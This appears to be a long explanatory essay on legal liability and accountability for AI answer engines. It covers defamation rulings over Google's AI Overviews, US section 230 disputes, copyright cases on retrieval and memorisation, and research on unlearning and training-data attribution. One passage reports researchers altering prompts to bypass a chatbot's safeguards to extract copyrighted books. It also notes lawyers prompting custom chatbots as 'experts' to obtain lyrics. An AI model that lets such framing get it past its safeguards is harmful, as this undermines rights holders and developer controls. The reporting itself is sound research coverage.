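The court rejected two of the publisher's requests. The first concerned a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require proof from Google. The second concerned a claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means and ran a debt collection business. The court found no such statement in either overview, although the text reproduced in LG München I ends by warning of "a known scheme" that does exactly this. Perhaps the judges read the sentence as describing the scheme, not the publisher, a distinction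 few readers would have made.

### Other European decisions

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed yet. Because the publisher sought an interim injunction, an appeal would end at the higher regional court in Munich. The Federal Court of Justice could consider the dispute only if the parties also litigated it in ordinary proceedings.

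Another court has followed the Munich judgment. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, Pfitzer (2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor. In August, a colleague told him what AI Mode produced when someone searched for his name together with the German word for being suspended from work. The answer attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to him, but all of these concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day. Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter in September didn't help either.

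On 24 September the regional court in Aachen prohibited the three versions of the text that the doctor had complained about. It relied expressly on the Munich court's view that AI search produces new statements, which the operator can check against their sources. The court also thought that Google could very easily have discovered that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is too optimistic as a general rule, since wrong objections can also lead a model to retract true statements. But the result does not depend on how well the AI reviews itself, because Google knew about the complaint and refused to do anything.

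In September 2025 the regional court in Frankfurt considered plastic surgeons' application for an injunction under competition law over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The court dismissed the application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. But the judges thought an objectively wrong overview could amount to unfair obstruction by a dominant company. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that this gives businesses a way to challenge false AI texts through antitrust law. The theory seems to fit companies that compete for visitors better than it fits private individuals.

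Later that month, the regional court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from claiming that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, so xAI would have had difficulty presenting it as a search result.

In 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm decided a case about a cosmetic treatment business with a chatbot on its website. The chatbot told visitors that the business's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had that qualification. When asked again, it gave the directors specialist titles that do not exist.

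The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false information about the doctors' qualifications. The Hamm court held the company responsible anyway. After a consumer association complained, the company had stopped the false claims by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as evidence that it had been in control of the chatbot all along. The case shows that an answer can be false even when the documents supplied to the system are accurate. The court also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could rule on responsibility for generated text before any case about AI Overviews reaches it. That ruling would be under consumer protection law.

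In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, referred newspaper publishers' complaints about Google's AI answers to the European Commission under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can examine how a very large search engine manages risks across its whole service, which a court hearing one person's complaint can't do. But this process isn't designed to correct a particular falsehood quickly.

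### The American dispute over section 230

In the United States, Section 230 may give an operator a defence that German law does not offer. It covers only information that someone else provided, and lawyers disagree about whether text generated by a model qualifies.

People who think section 230 can protect AI summaries point out that a model learns from text that other people wrote, and generates an answer only when a user asks for one. Congress expected online services to use software that digests other people's content, and summarising a web page seems to be a way of digesting it. They can also cite O'Kroley's case, in which section 230 protected Google even though its snippet was misleading.

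Opponents reply that O'Kroley's snippet consisted entirely of words from the original page. A model generates the wording of its answer, so the company that runs it seems to be responsible at least "in part" for creating that wording, which is enough to lose the protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during Supreme Court arguments in Gonzalez v. Google, when he gave AI that writes poetry or polemics as an example of going beyond selecting or digesting content. His remark is not binding, and the court decided the case without interpreting section 230. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the section, have also said they do not think it covers generative AI.

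The "material contribution" test from the Roommates.com case might produce different results for different sentences in the same answer. If an overview accurately summarises a page that calls a dentist a fraud, the accusation came from the page, but if it confuses the dentist with a convicted namesake, the operator's system created the accusation. A court that took this approach would make liability depend on whether the source supports the statement, which the German judgments stop short of doing. The court would need to know what the cited page contained, and perhaps whether the statement came from that page.

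Even without section 230, an American claimant has more to prove than the Munich publisher did. Defamation requires a false statement that readers would take as fact, and the claimant generally has to prove the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

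Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, failed on all of these points. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT warned that it could not open the link, but later generated a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon worked out that the summary was false and never published it.

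In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, because ChatGPT had given warnings and he had the real complaint. She also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice and had suffered no damage. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on cases where a reader believes an answer and acts on it. The judge treated warnings quite differently from the Munich court, which thought that a general awareness of AI's mistakes was no excuse. However, the overview in the Munich case did not carry a specific warning like ChatGPT's about the link.

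Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim of damage. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The company says that the pages Google cited did not report one either, and that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the statement. The facts resemble those in Munich, but the company wants compensation, not just an order to stop.

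The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Google in Delaware in 2025. He alleges that its AI models produced false statements that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes, some of them with links to news stories that did not exist. In November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had used developer tools to provoke the false answers and had not identified anyone misled by them. By the end of that year, no court had ruled on Google's liability in either Starbuck's case or Wolf River's.

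### The case against treating operators as publishers

A publisher can read an article before printing it, but an answer engine generates a new text for each search, so its operator has to rely on automated checks instead of human review. If operators were liable for every false sentence from the moment it appeared, their safest response would be to generate no answers about people and companies in trouble.

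This would also suppress true information. Someone who searches for a company's name with the word "scam" may be about to send it money, and would benefit from a summary of other customers' experiences. Dishonest companies have a strong incentive to complain about such summaries. Under the Munich court's rule on reviews, Google would have to show that the customers were telling the truth. It usually can't, so it would probably remove the summary. The judges in Zeran had the same worry.

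The Munich court gave this concern little weight. It classed some of the statements about the publisher as opinions, which German law strongly protects, but reasoned that an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction. It regarded the overview mainly as part of Google's business. That may be right about Google's own freedom of expression, but readers also have an interest in receiving warnings, whether a person or an algorithm writes them.

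These objections are much weaker once someone has complained and the cited pages plainly don't support the statement. Google then only has to read its own sources, without deciding whether a customer or a company is telling the truth. Removing the statement also takes nothing away from the debate on those pages, because nobody there had made the claim.

A duty to compare a disputed answer with its sources would therefore have protected the Munich publisher without requiring Google to investigate every bad review. If the source itself contained the falsehood, the operator could keep something like a search engine's lighter duties, and the victim could still sue the author. However, a victim has to find the statement before complaining about it. A colleague happened to tell the doctor in Aachen, but an answer that appears once, to one employer or customer, may harm someone who never learns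 of it.

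## Does copyright law treat retrieved text differently from memorised text?

An AI answer can infringe copyright by staying too close to its source, just as it can defame someone by departing from it. Developers copy pages to train a model, and the trained weights may retain some of the text. A retrieval system also copies a page when it fetches it, and the answer may then repeat the page's wording. Courts have begun to treat these acts differently, which could affect what kind of system a company prefers to build.

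### The Lake Balaton case

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of articles from those sites between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the company relies on a right the EU gave press publishers in 2019 and claims no copyright in the articles. The right lets publishers control how online services copy their articles and make them available to the public.

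One of the articles reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article said nothing about a pool. (One of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on the questions the Hungarian judges had referred. Advocates General's opinions do not bind the court, though it often follows them. The court has not yet ruled. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as "under deliberation", and Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reported that the court had set no date for its judgment.

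### Why retrieval is an "online use" and training is not

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publishers' right also covers only "online use", which in Szpunar's view doesn't include training.

When Gemini retrieves an article from the web, it does so to answer a question someone has just asked. A developer may train a model on the same article years before anyone asks about it, and no reader receives the article during training. Retrieval is the more likely source of Gemini's answer about dolphins in Lake Balaton. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls it highly improbable that the alleged infringement came from copies made during training.

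Ordinary copyright isn't limited to online use, so Szpunar also considers whether it restricts training. He accepts that training involves copying, but he thinks the EU's exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text and data, usually permits it. According to Cornelißen, this exception has two limits. Developers need lawful access, so they can't collect text from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. They must also respect a machine-readable objection from the rights holder, such as an entry in robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may collect.

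Scholars disagree about whether training copies anything. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that it is, because developers usually copy articles into a computer's memory to analyse them, and even a temporary copy can count as reproduction. The two arguments partly address different issues, since it is hard to deny that developers make copies on their own computers, whatever the model's weights turn out to contain.

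### When does an answer copy the article?

A chatbot can use an article online without infringing the publisher's right. Advocate General Szpunar proposes two ways it would infringe, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

One question is how the chatbot obtained the article. Fetching a page can involve making technical copies that no user sees. Operators can make these copies without permission in some circumstances, but not if the chatbot gets around an effective barrier, such as a paywall or a block on scraping. In that case, an operator could infringe copyright even if the answer copied nothing from the article.

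The other concerns the answer's wording. Anyone may repeat the facts in a news story, because the right protects the publisher's investment in producing an article and doesn't give the publisher a monopoly on the news. An answer reproduces an article if it reuses its form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo adds that paraphrasing does not automatically protect the operator. So Gemini could safely report that Kozsó had dreamed of the dolphins for more than 20 years, but it probably couldn't retell the whole article in the same order with a few words changed.

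This test is narrower than publishers might want. Someone who learns all the facts from Gemini may never visit the website, which earns its money from advertisements, but the lost visit matters only if the answer also borrows the wording. The American judges in the Google Books case reached a similar result in their example of a student who looks up the year Roosevelt caught polio.

In Szpunar's view, a chatbot also makes an article available to the public if its answers to relevant questions systematically contain recognisable wording from it. He would hold the operator responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the operator has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

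Under Szpunar's test, adding a link to the answer doesn't change whether it infringes, because neither part depends on whether the answer names its source. The publishers' right exempts hyperlinks and very short extracts, so Google can link to the dolphin article without permission. But Szpunar concludes that these exemptions do not clearly cover what the chatbot does.

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* (2025), Like Company accepts that it let Google display its content in search results, but not in the chatbot. Szpunar sides with the publisher, partly because Google uses the same crawlers for search and the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also lose its place in search results. Schrepel (2026), in *The first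 AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that this undermines Szpunar's claim that publishers can bargain from a strong position by withholding their articles. The objection seems right, at least for publishers that depend on Google for readers.

Advocate General Szpunar took the same view of consent on 19 November in an opinion about a Belgian law. In his view, a service that reuses an article already online performs a separate act covered by the publisher's exclusive right (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

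Like Company could lose its case even if the court accepts its legal argument. Szpunar thought that the dolphin answer probably did not meet his test and that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents his opinion as bad news for Google. The invented pool is unlikely to have helped the publisher, because an answer that strays from an article copies less of it. The kind of error that exposes an operator to defamation claims can therefore reduce its exposure under the publishers' right.

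The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had warned the court in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences and foreign AI services without securing creators' consent or a fair distribution of the revenue. Under Szpunar's test, operators could summarise news without a licence, provided they used their own words and respected technical barriers.

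### Song lyrics in the weights

A model can also repeat text without fetching it. In November 2025 a Munich court considered this in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over nine song lyrics that OpenAI had used as training data, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". When its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, it produced the lyrics in altered form without searching online.

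According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorised a text by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies under German law because the weights fixed them in physical form and the chatbot could make them perceptible. The court considered it irrelevant that nobody could identify a separate record of each song among the parameters.

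The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A user who provokes a model into repeating a text might take over that responsibility, but the court did not think that a simple question was enough. (The lawyers had told some custom versions of the chatbot that they were experts who could reproduce any lyrics in full, which makes those tests a little less simple.)

The judges read the text and data mining exception more narrowly than Szpunar does. They thought it covered the copies a developer makes when assembling training material, but not copies made in training the model. If the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar, that part of the ruling will be hard to defend. OpenAI might still lose because GEMA had published an objection to text and data mining on its website, though OpenAI could dispute whether the objection was machine-readable. Bavaria's case law database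 lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court but gives no decision date.

One week before the Munich ruling, an English judge reached a different conclusion about weights. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which trained its image generator Stable Diffusion partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

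Getty then argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it would have to contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had. Getty won only a limited trademark claim about watermarks in some generated images. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy issue.

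The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had shown the Munich judges recognisable lyrics that could only have come from the weights. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. It argued instead that making the model would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. An English court that saw a model reproduce a protected text with search turned off might well find that the model contained a copy.

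### How much text can researchers get out?

The importance of these rulings depends partly on how often models memorise long texts. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They divided books into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and directly calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

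For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for passages that made up about 42% of the first Harry Potter book and about 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Popular books probably appear in training data many times, as quotations and as full copies, so measuring one book doesn't reveal much about another.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave commercial chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue until they stopped or refused. The researchers counted only long passages that were nearly identical to the original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers altered their prompts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's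 GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before refusing to continue. The other three models reproduced far more than researchers could obtain from Google Books' snippets, which was no more than 16% of a book.

These experiments show what a determined user could obtain from models that developers have since replaced, but not that ordinary users often receive long copied passages. At the hearing in the Like Company case, a judge asked about memorisation. Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced particular articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

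### The American cases

American judges have so far been fairly lenient about training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use, and called it "exceedingly transformative". The writers who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing text, and Alsup said the case would be different if they had. He did not extend fair use to the millions of pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

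Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit brought by Kadrey and other authors. In tests, Meta's models never produced more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, which fits the low figure for *Sandman Slim*. But Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The authors lost mainly because they offered no useful evidence of such flooding.

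In an earlier case, Thomson Reuters defeated Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal rulings to train a competing legal search tool. The court rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and Ross appealed. Ross's tool showed users judges' opinions but not the summaries, so training can infringe even if the product never displays the copied text.

The suits over retrieval concern the answers that users see. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued the AI company Cohere in New York in February 2025. They allege that its models delivered full copies of their articles, or close summaries that replaced them. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the claim about summaries to proceed, without deciding whether Cohere had infringed copyright. Cohere argued that its system had only restated facts, but she found it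 plausible that some of the answers had also taken the articles' style and structure.

Perplexity, which runs an answer engine, faces similar complaints. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued it in October 2024, alleging that it copied their articles into its search index and repeated them in its answers. The publishers cited Perplexity's invitation to users to "skip the links". In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case or move it out of New York. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Perplexity the next month, and the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times sued in December. By the end of 2025, no American court had decided whether fair use covers an answer engine's summaries of retrieved news.

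Existing case law gives these publishers a better argument than most authors have against training. Meltwater lost its fair use defence when it sent customers excerpts of stories that few of them clicked through to read. A generated summary can also replace the original story. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office considered retrieval less likely to be transformative if it summarises news articles instead of linking to them. However, the report doesn't bind judges, and a summary that takes only facts needs no fair use defence.

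### Is it riskier to show the sources?

TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* argues that training and retrieved output should be analysed as separate acts, since an answer may summarise the live web and have no connection to the training data. If courts do this, they could end up giving more protection to models that answer from memory than to answer engines, even though the models are harder to check. Such models rely on training, which American judges have mostly accepted and Szpunar thinks is usually permitted. An answer engine needs the same training, but it also copies pages for each answer and may follow their wording closely.

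Retrieval with a citation also makes infringement easier to prove. A publisher can open the cited page and compare it with the answer in a few minutes. If an answer comes from the weights and has no citation, the publisher may need experiments like GEMA's to show where the wording came from, and this may be impossible if the answer is a loose paraphrase.

A citation can itself create a legal risk. The publishers suing Cohere also claim trademark infringement, because its model produced invented articles under their names when retrieval was off. In one example, the model attributed to the Guardian an article that mixed up the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The Guardian would have found it much harder to bring a trademark claim if the invented article had not carried its name.

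Together these risks could encourage a company to leave out citations, rely more on what its model has memorised, or retrieve only from publishers it has licences with. Leaving out citations or relying more on memorised text would make answers harder to check without making them more accurate. With licences, the company would at least pay those publishers, but readers would see a narrower range of sources.

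But a company that fetches an article and repeats it has copied it whether or not it links to the source, and its records may reveal the copying in court. In The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Citations may also help in Europe, where the copyright exception for quotation normally requires whoever quotes a work to name the source.

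Memorised text also carries serious risks. Anthropic's settlement concerned books it had collected for its library, not articles it had retrieved. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in both its models and its answers, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. An operator can remove an article from a search index, but removing a song from the weights may require retraining the model. Filters can stop the chatbot from printing the song, but on the Munich court's reasoning the model would still contain a copy.

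A company can't avoid retrieval for news, because the model's weights contain nothing about events after training. Companies have more incentive to rely on memory for encyclopedias, recipes and other material that changes slowly, where a model might answer most questions without fetching a page.

The claim is partly right. A system that fetches an article and retells it closely probably carries more copyright risk than one that states the same facts from memory, but the extra risk comes from copying the article, not from naming it. An operator that gives a short answer in its own words and links to an openly available article should face little risk under Szpunar's test.

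Even this advice has a drawback for readers. A verbatim quotation is the easiest kind of answer to check, but it is also the clearest kind of copying. The exemption for very short extracts probably covers a phrase or a brief sentence. An operator that wants to avoid infringement therefore has a reason to make its model reword longer passages, and each rewording may introduce an error.

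## Is an answer built from retrieved pages easier to hold to account than one from memory?

Copyright gives some companies a reason to rely less on pages they fetch and more on what their models have memorised. Information scientists were already arguing about that choice before answer engines became common. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, proposed replacing the search index with a language model. An index records which words appear on which pages. A conventional search engine uses it to find candidate pages, ranks them, and leaves people to look for the answer themselves. Metzler and colleagues, who all worked at Google, thought that people with a question would rather consult an expert. They wanted to train one model on the whole collection of documents and have it answer directly. (They presented this as a research proposal, not as a plan for any Google product.)

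"Rethinking Search: Making Domain Experts out of Dilettantes" called the language models of the time dilettantes because a model can learn from its training text that the sky is blue without learning which documents the statement came from. The paper proposed a model that would also learn how statements relate to documents. If someone asked about the benefits and risks of red wine, this model would generate a coherent answer with references.

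Metzler and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to add new documents efficiently without damaging what a model had already learned, or how to make it forget a document removed for legal or privacy reasons. Errors were also hard to fix. Engineers can often repair a conventional search engine by adding a rule, but with a neural network it is often unclear "what modeling knobs one should turn".

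Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, replied that the proposal misunderstood both language models and the reasons people search. The objection about why people search would hold even if the technical problems were solved. For example, the right number for a 24-hour advice nurse in the United States depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. A list of links shows which organisation each number belongs to, so the searcher has a chance to notice this, while a generated answer is likely to give a single number. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) reports that a friend of Bender's had this problem, and waited on hold for a long time before reaching a nurse who couldn't help.

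Shah told MIT Technology Review (2022) that a single answer hides its sources and any disagreement between them. He and Bender want search tools to show sources prominently and help people compare them. They accept that direct answers work well for simple look-ups, and that ordinary search results can also mislead. A system that takes its answer from a web page can still present an insult as a fact. In 2021, Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India with a snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak.

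Both sides wanted references but disagreed about who should compare the sources. Today's answer engines compromise by keeping the index and adding a model that summarises the search results. This makes updating and deleting information much easier than in the 2021 proposal, but it only partly meets Shah and Bender's objection, because the model still merges the sources before the reader sees them.

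### One false claim in two systems

Suppose a reporter confuses two dentists, and a local newspaper's website wrongly says that one of them, Nora Quill, has lost her licence. A patient asks two chatbots about her. One retrieves the article and cites it. The other can't search the web, but its training data included the article, and it repeats the false claim from memory.

| Task | Answer built from retrieved pages | Answer from parametric memory |
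|---|---|---|
| Finding the origin | Follow the citation, which usually leads to the article | Search the web for a likely source, or ask the developer to trace one |
| Inspecting it | Anyone can read the article and see who published it | Researchers with access to the weights can run tests, but there is no passage to read |
| Correcting the error | The newspaper edits the article and the engine fetches it again | The developer has to change the model or filter its answers |
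| Deleting the source | The operator removes the page from its index | The developer has to retrain the model or approximate the effect |
| Keeping up to date | New pages can affect answers as soon as the engine fetches them | The model learns nothing new until the developer trains it again |
| Reconstructing an old answer | The operator needs the prompt, the model and copies of the passages | The developer needs the prompt, the model and its settings |

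With retrieval, Quill can first write to the newspaper. Once it corrects the article and the engine replaces its stored copy, the chatbot's answer should change. If other websites have republished the article, the engine may retrieve one of their copies instead, so she has to find those too. She can also ask the operator to exclude a page, which helps if its owner refuses to correct it or has gone out of business. This could take weeks, but at each step she knows whom to ask and can check whether the page has changed.

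Fast updating also means that a false article published in the morning could affect a retrieved answer by the afternoon. A model trained last year couldn't repeat that article from memory.

If the accusation comes from memory, the newspaper's correction has no effect on the model. The developer could retrain the model without the article, but *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls the cost of complete retraining prohibitive. Researchers have therefore developed *unlearning* methods, which try to remove a document's influence from an existing model. The method in *Revisiting the Past* uses copies of the model saved earlier in training to estimate what the document changed, and counteracts that change. It often did better than other unlearning methods, but precisely reversing a document's influence is still a major challenge.

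*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes an exact method in which the developer logs the training run and later replays it with the contribution of the deleted records set to zero. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the researchers deleted a random 5% of the records and obtained exactly the intended weights. The method requires logging the run as it happens, so it can't help Quill with a model whose developer kept no log.

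Even exact deletion may not remove the claim. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half. On 3,221 facts that the full text supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also infer a fact from related text. If Quill's name resembles the other dentist's, a model could generate the accusation without having been trained on the mistaken article.

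In practice, the developer would probably add an instruction or a filter, as the cosmetic treatment business in the Hamm case did. This can work within hours. But a narrow filter may miss a reworded accusation, and a filter that blocks every answer naming Quill would also block harmless ones, such as those giving her opening hours.

Some chatbots keep a third kind of record, a memory of earlier conversations. If a patient's chatbot has stored the accusation there, correcting the article won't remove it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that information a ChatGPT user deletes from the stored summaries can remain in the chat history. Text stored outside the weights is easier to delete, but somebody still has to find every copy.

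An old answer is easier to reconstruct if it came from memory. A developer that has kept the weights, the prompt and the settings can in principle generate the same text again, without needing copies of web pages. This would confirm that the model generated the accusation but not show where the accusation came from, which Quill needs to know to correct it.

### Tracing a claim with influence functions

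*Influence functions* are a common method of training data attribution that avoids retraining the model. They rely on the *loss*, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to a piece of text. As Sindlinger and colleagues define it, the score for a training document $z$ and an output $z'$ is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

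Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta^*$ are the trained weights. Each $\nabla_\theta L$ is a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how sensitive the loss is to each weight. The gradient for $z$ shows how training on the document changes the weights, and the gradient for $z'$ shows how much such a change affects the loss on the output. $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse turns the document's gradient into an estimate of how much the weights would change without the document. A high score means the model would probably have given the output a lower probability if it had not been trained on the document.

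The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Inverting $H$ for billions of weights also takes far too much memory and computation, so researchers use approximations.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied an approximation called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched all 365 million passages in its training data, which required an index of 87 terabytes. For about 5,400 facts, they checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. TrackStar found such a passage for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25, an ordinary keyword search that uses no information from the model.

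However, training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than two and a half times as much as training it on BM25's. The passages that most influence an answer are often not the ones that state it. For example, the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked first was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu.

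An influence function might rank an article about another dentist above the newspaper's mistaken report, and the ranking could even be right about what influenced the model. But Quill couldn't use it to find out whom to ask for a correction.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on facts their models had learned from known sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In the Wikipedia model, one of the better methods mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one half, such as Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame" or unfair compensation. Their models were tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models. The methods may therefore work better on large models, but these are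 also where they cost the most to run.

The choice of method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from other methods. If Quill sued the developer, each side could present a ranking from the method that favored it.

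*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its results by retraining. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes a way to predict quickly what a model would do if trained without certain data. However, the preparation may take as much computing as training the model, and the experiments used a miniature model called microgpt.

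### Matching an answer against the training text

Another approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer, without using the model's weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Its index alphabetically sorts the text following every position in the data, so the tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those least likely to occur by chance. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation.

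OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It runs on a single machine without a GPU, although the index needs 40 terabytes of fast storage. This makes it practical to offer to every user, unlike influence functions.

The tool shows that a phrase was in the training data. Liu and colleagues caution that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer, and that users should not treat it as a citation. If OLMo repeated a sentence from the newspaper's article about Quill, the tool would probably find the article, but if the model reworded the accusation, the tool might find only stock phrases from articles about other people. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with code. When the researchers renamed variables, longer passages broke up into short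 matches that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

A developer also needs the complete training data to run such a search. Commercial developers have their own data, so they could build a similar tool, but most keep that data secret. Showing users the matching documents would reveal copyrighted and personal material, and might help publishers who want to sue.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

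A developer could instead train the model to cite documents from memory, as Metzler and colleagues had hoped. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt, in which the model learns to associate the text of each training document with an identifier. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia, scientific papers, ordinary web pages and newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers.

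Adding the title to the end of each document helped little. Training worked better on practice material that another model wrote from the documents. Some of it named a document and asked about its contents, and some combined facts from several documents and cited each one. This taught the model to recall facts from a given source and to name the source of a given fact. The practice material was about seven times as long as the original text.

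In a model with 7 billion parameters, *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statements, rose from 2.4% to 32.6% on questions about scientific papers. On the other three sets of questions, it ended up between 24% and 31%. The model could cite only titles from a list of real sources, so it could not invent one, but most of its citations still did not support their statements. Larger models did better, and results were still improving when the researchers stopped adding training data.

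The method takes less computation per answer, because the retrieval system Huang and colleagues used for comparison processed about 130 times as much input per question. But even a correct title would not show where the claim about Quill came from, because the article might support the accusation without having influenced it.

### Keeping some texts out of the weights

Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding before training which texts to keep out of the training data. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on permissively licensed text. Legally riskier text is kept in a separate datastore, which the model retrieves from when it generates an answer.

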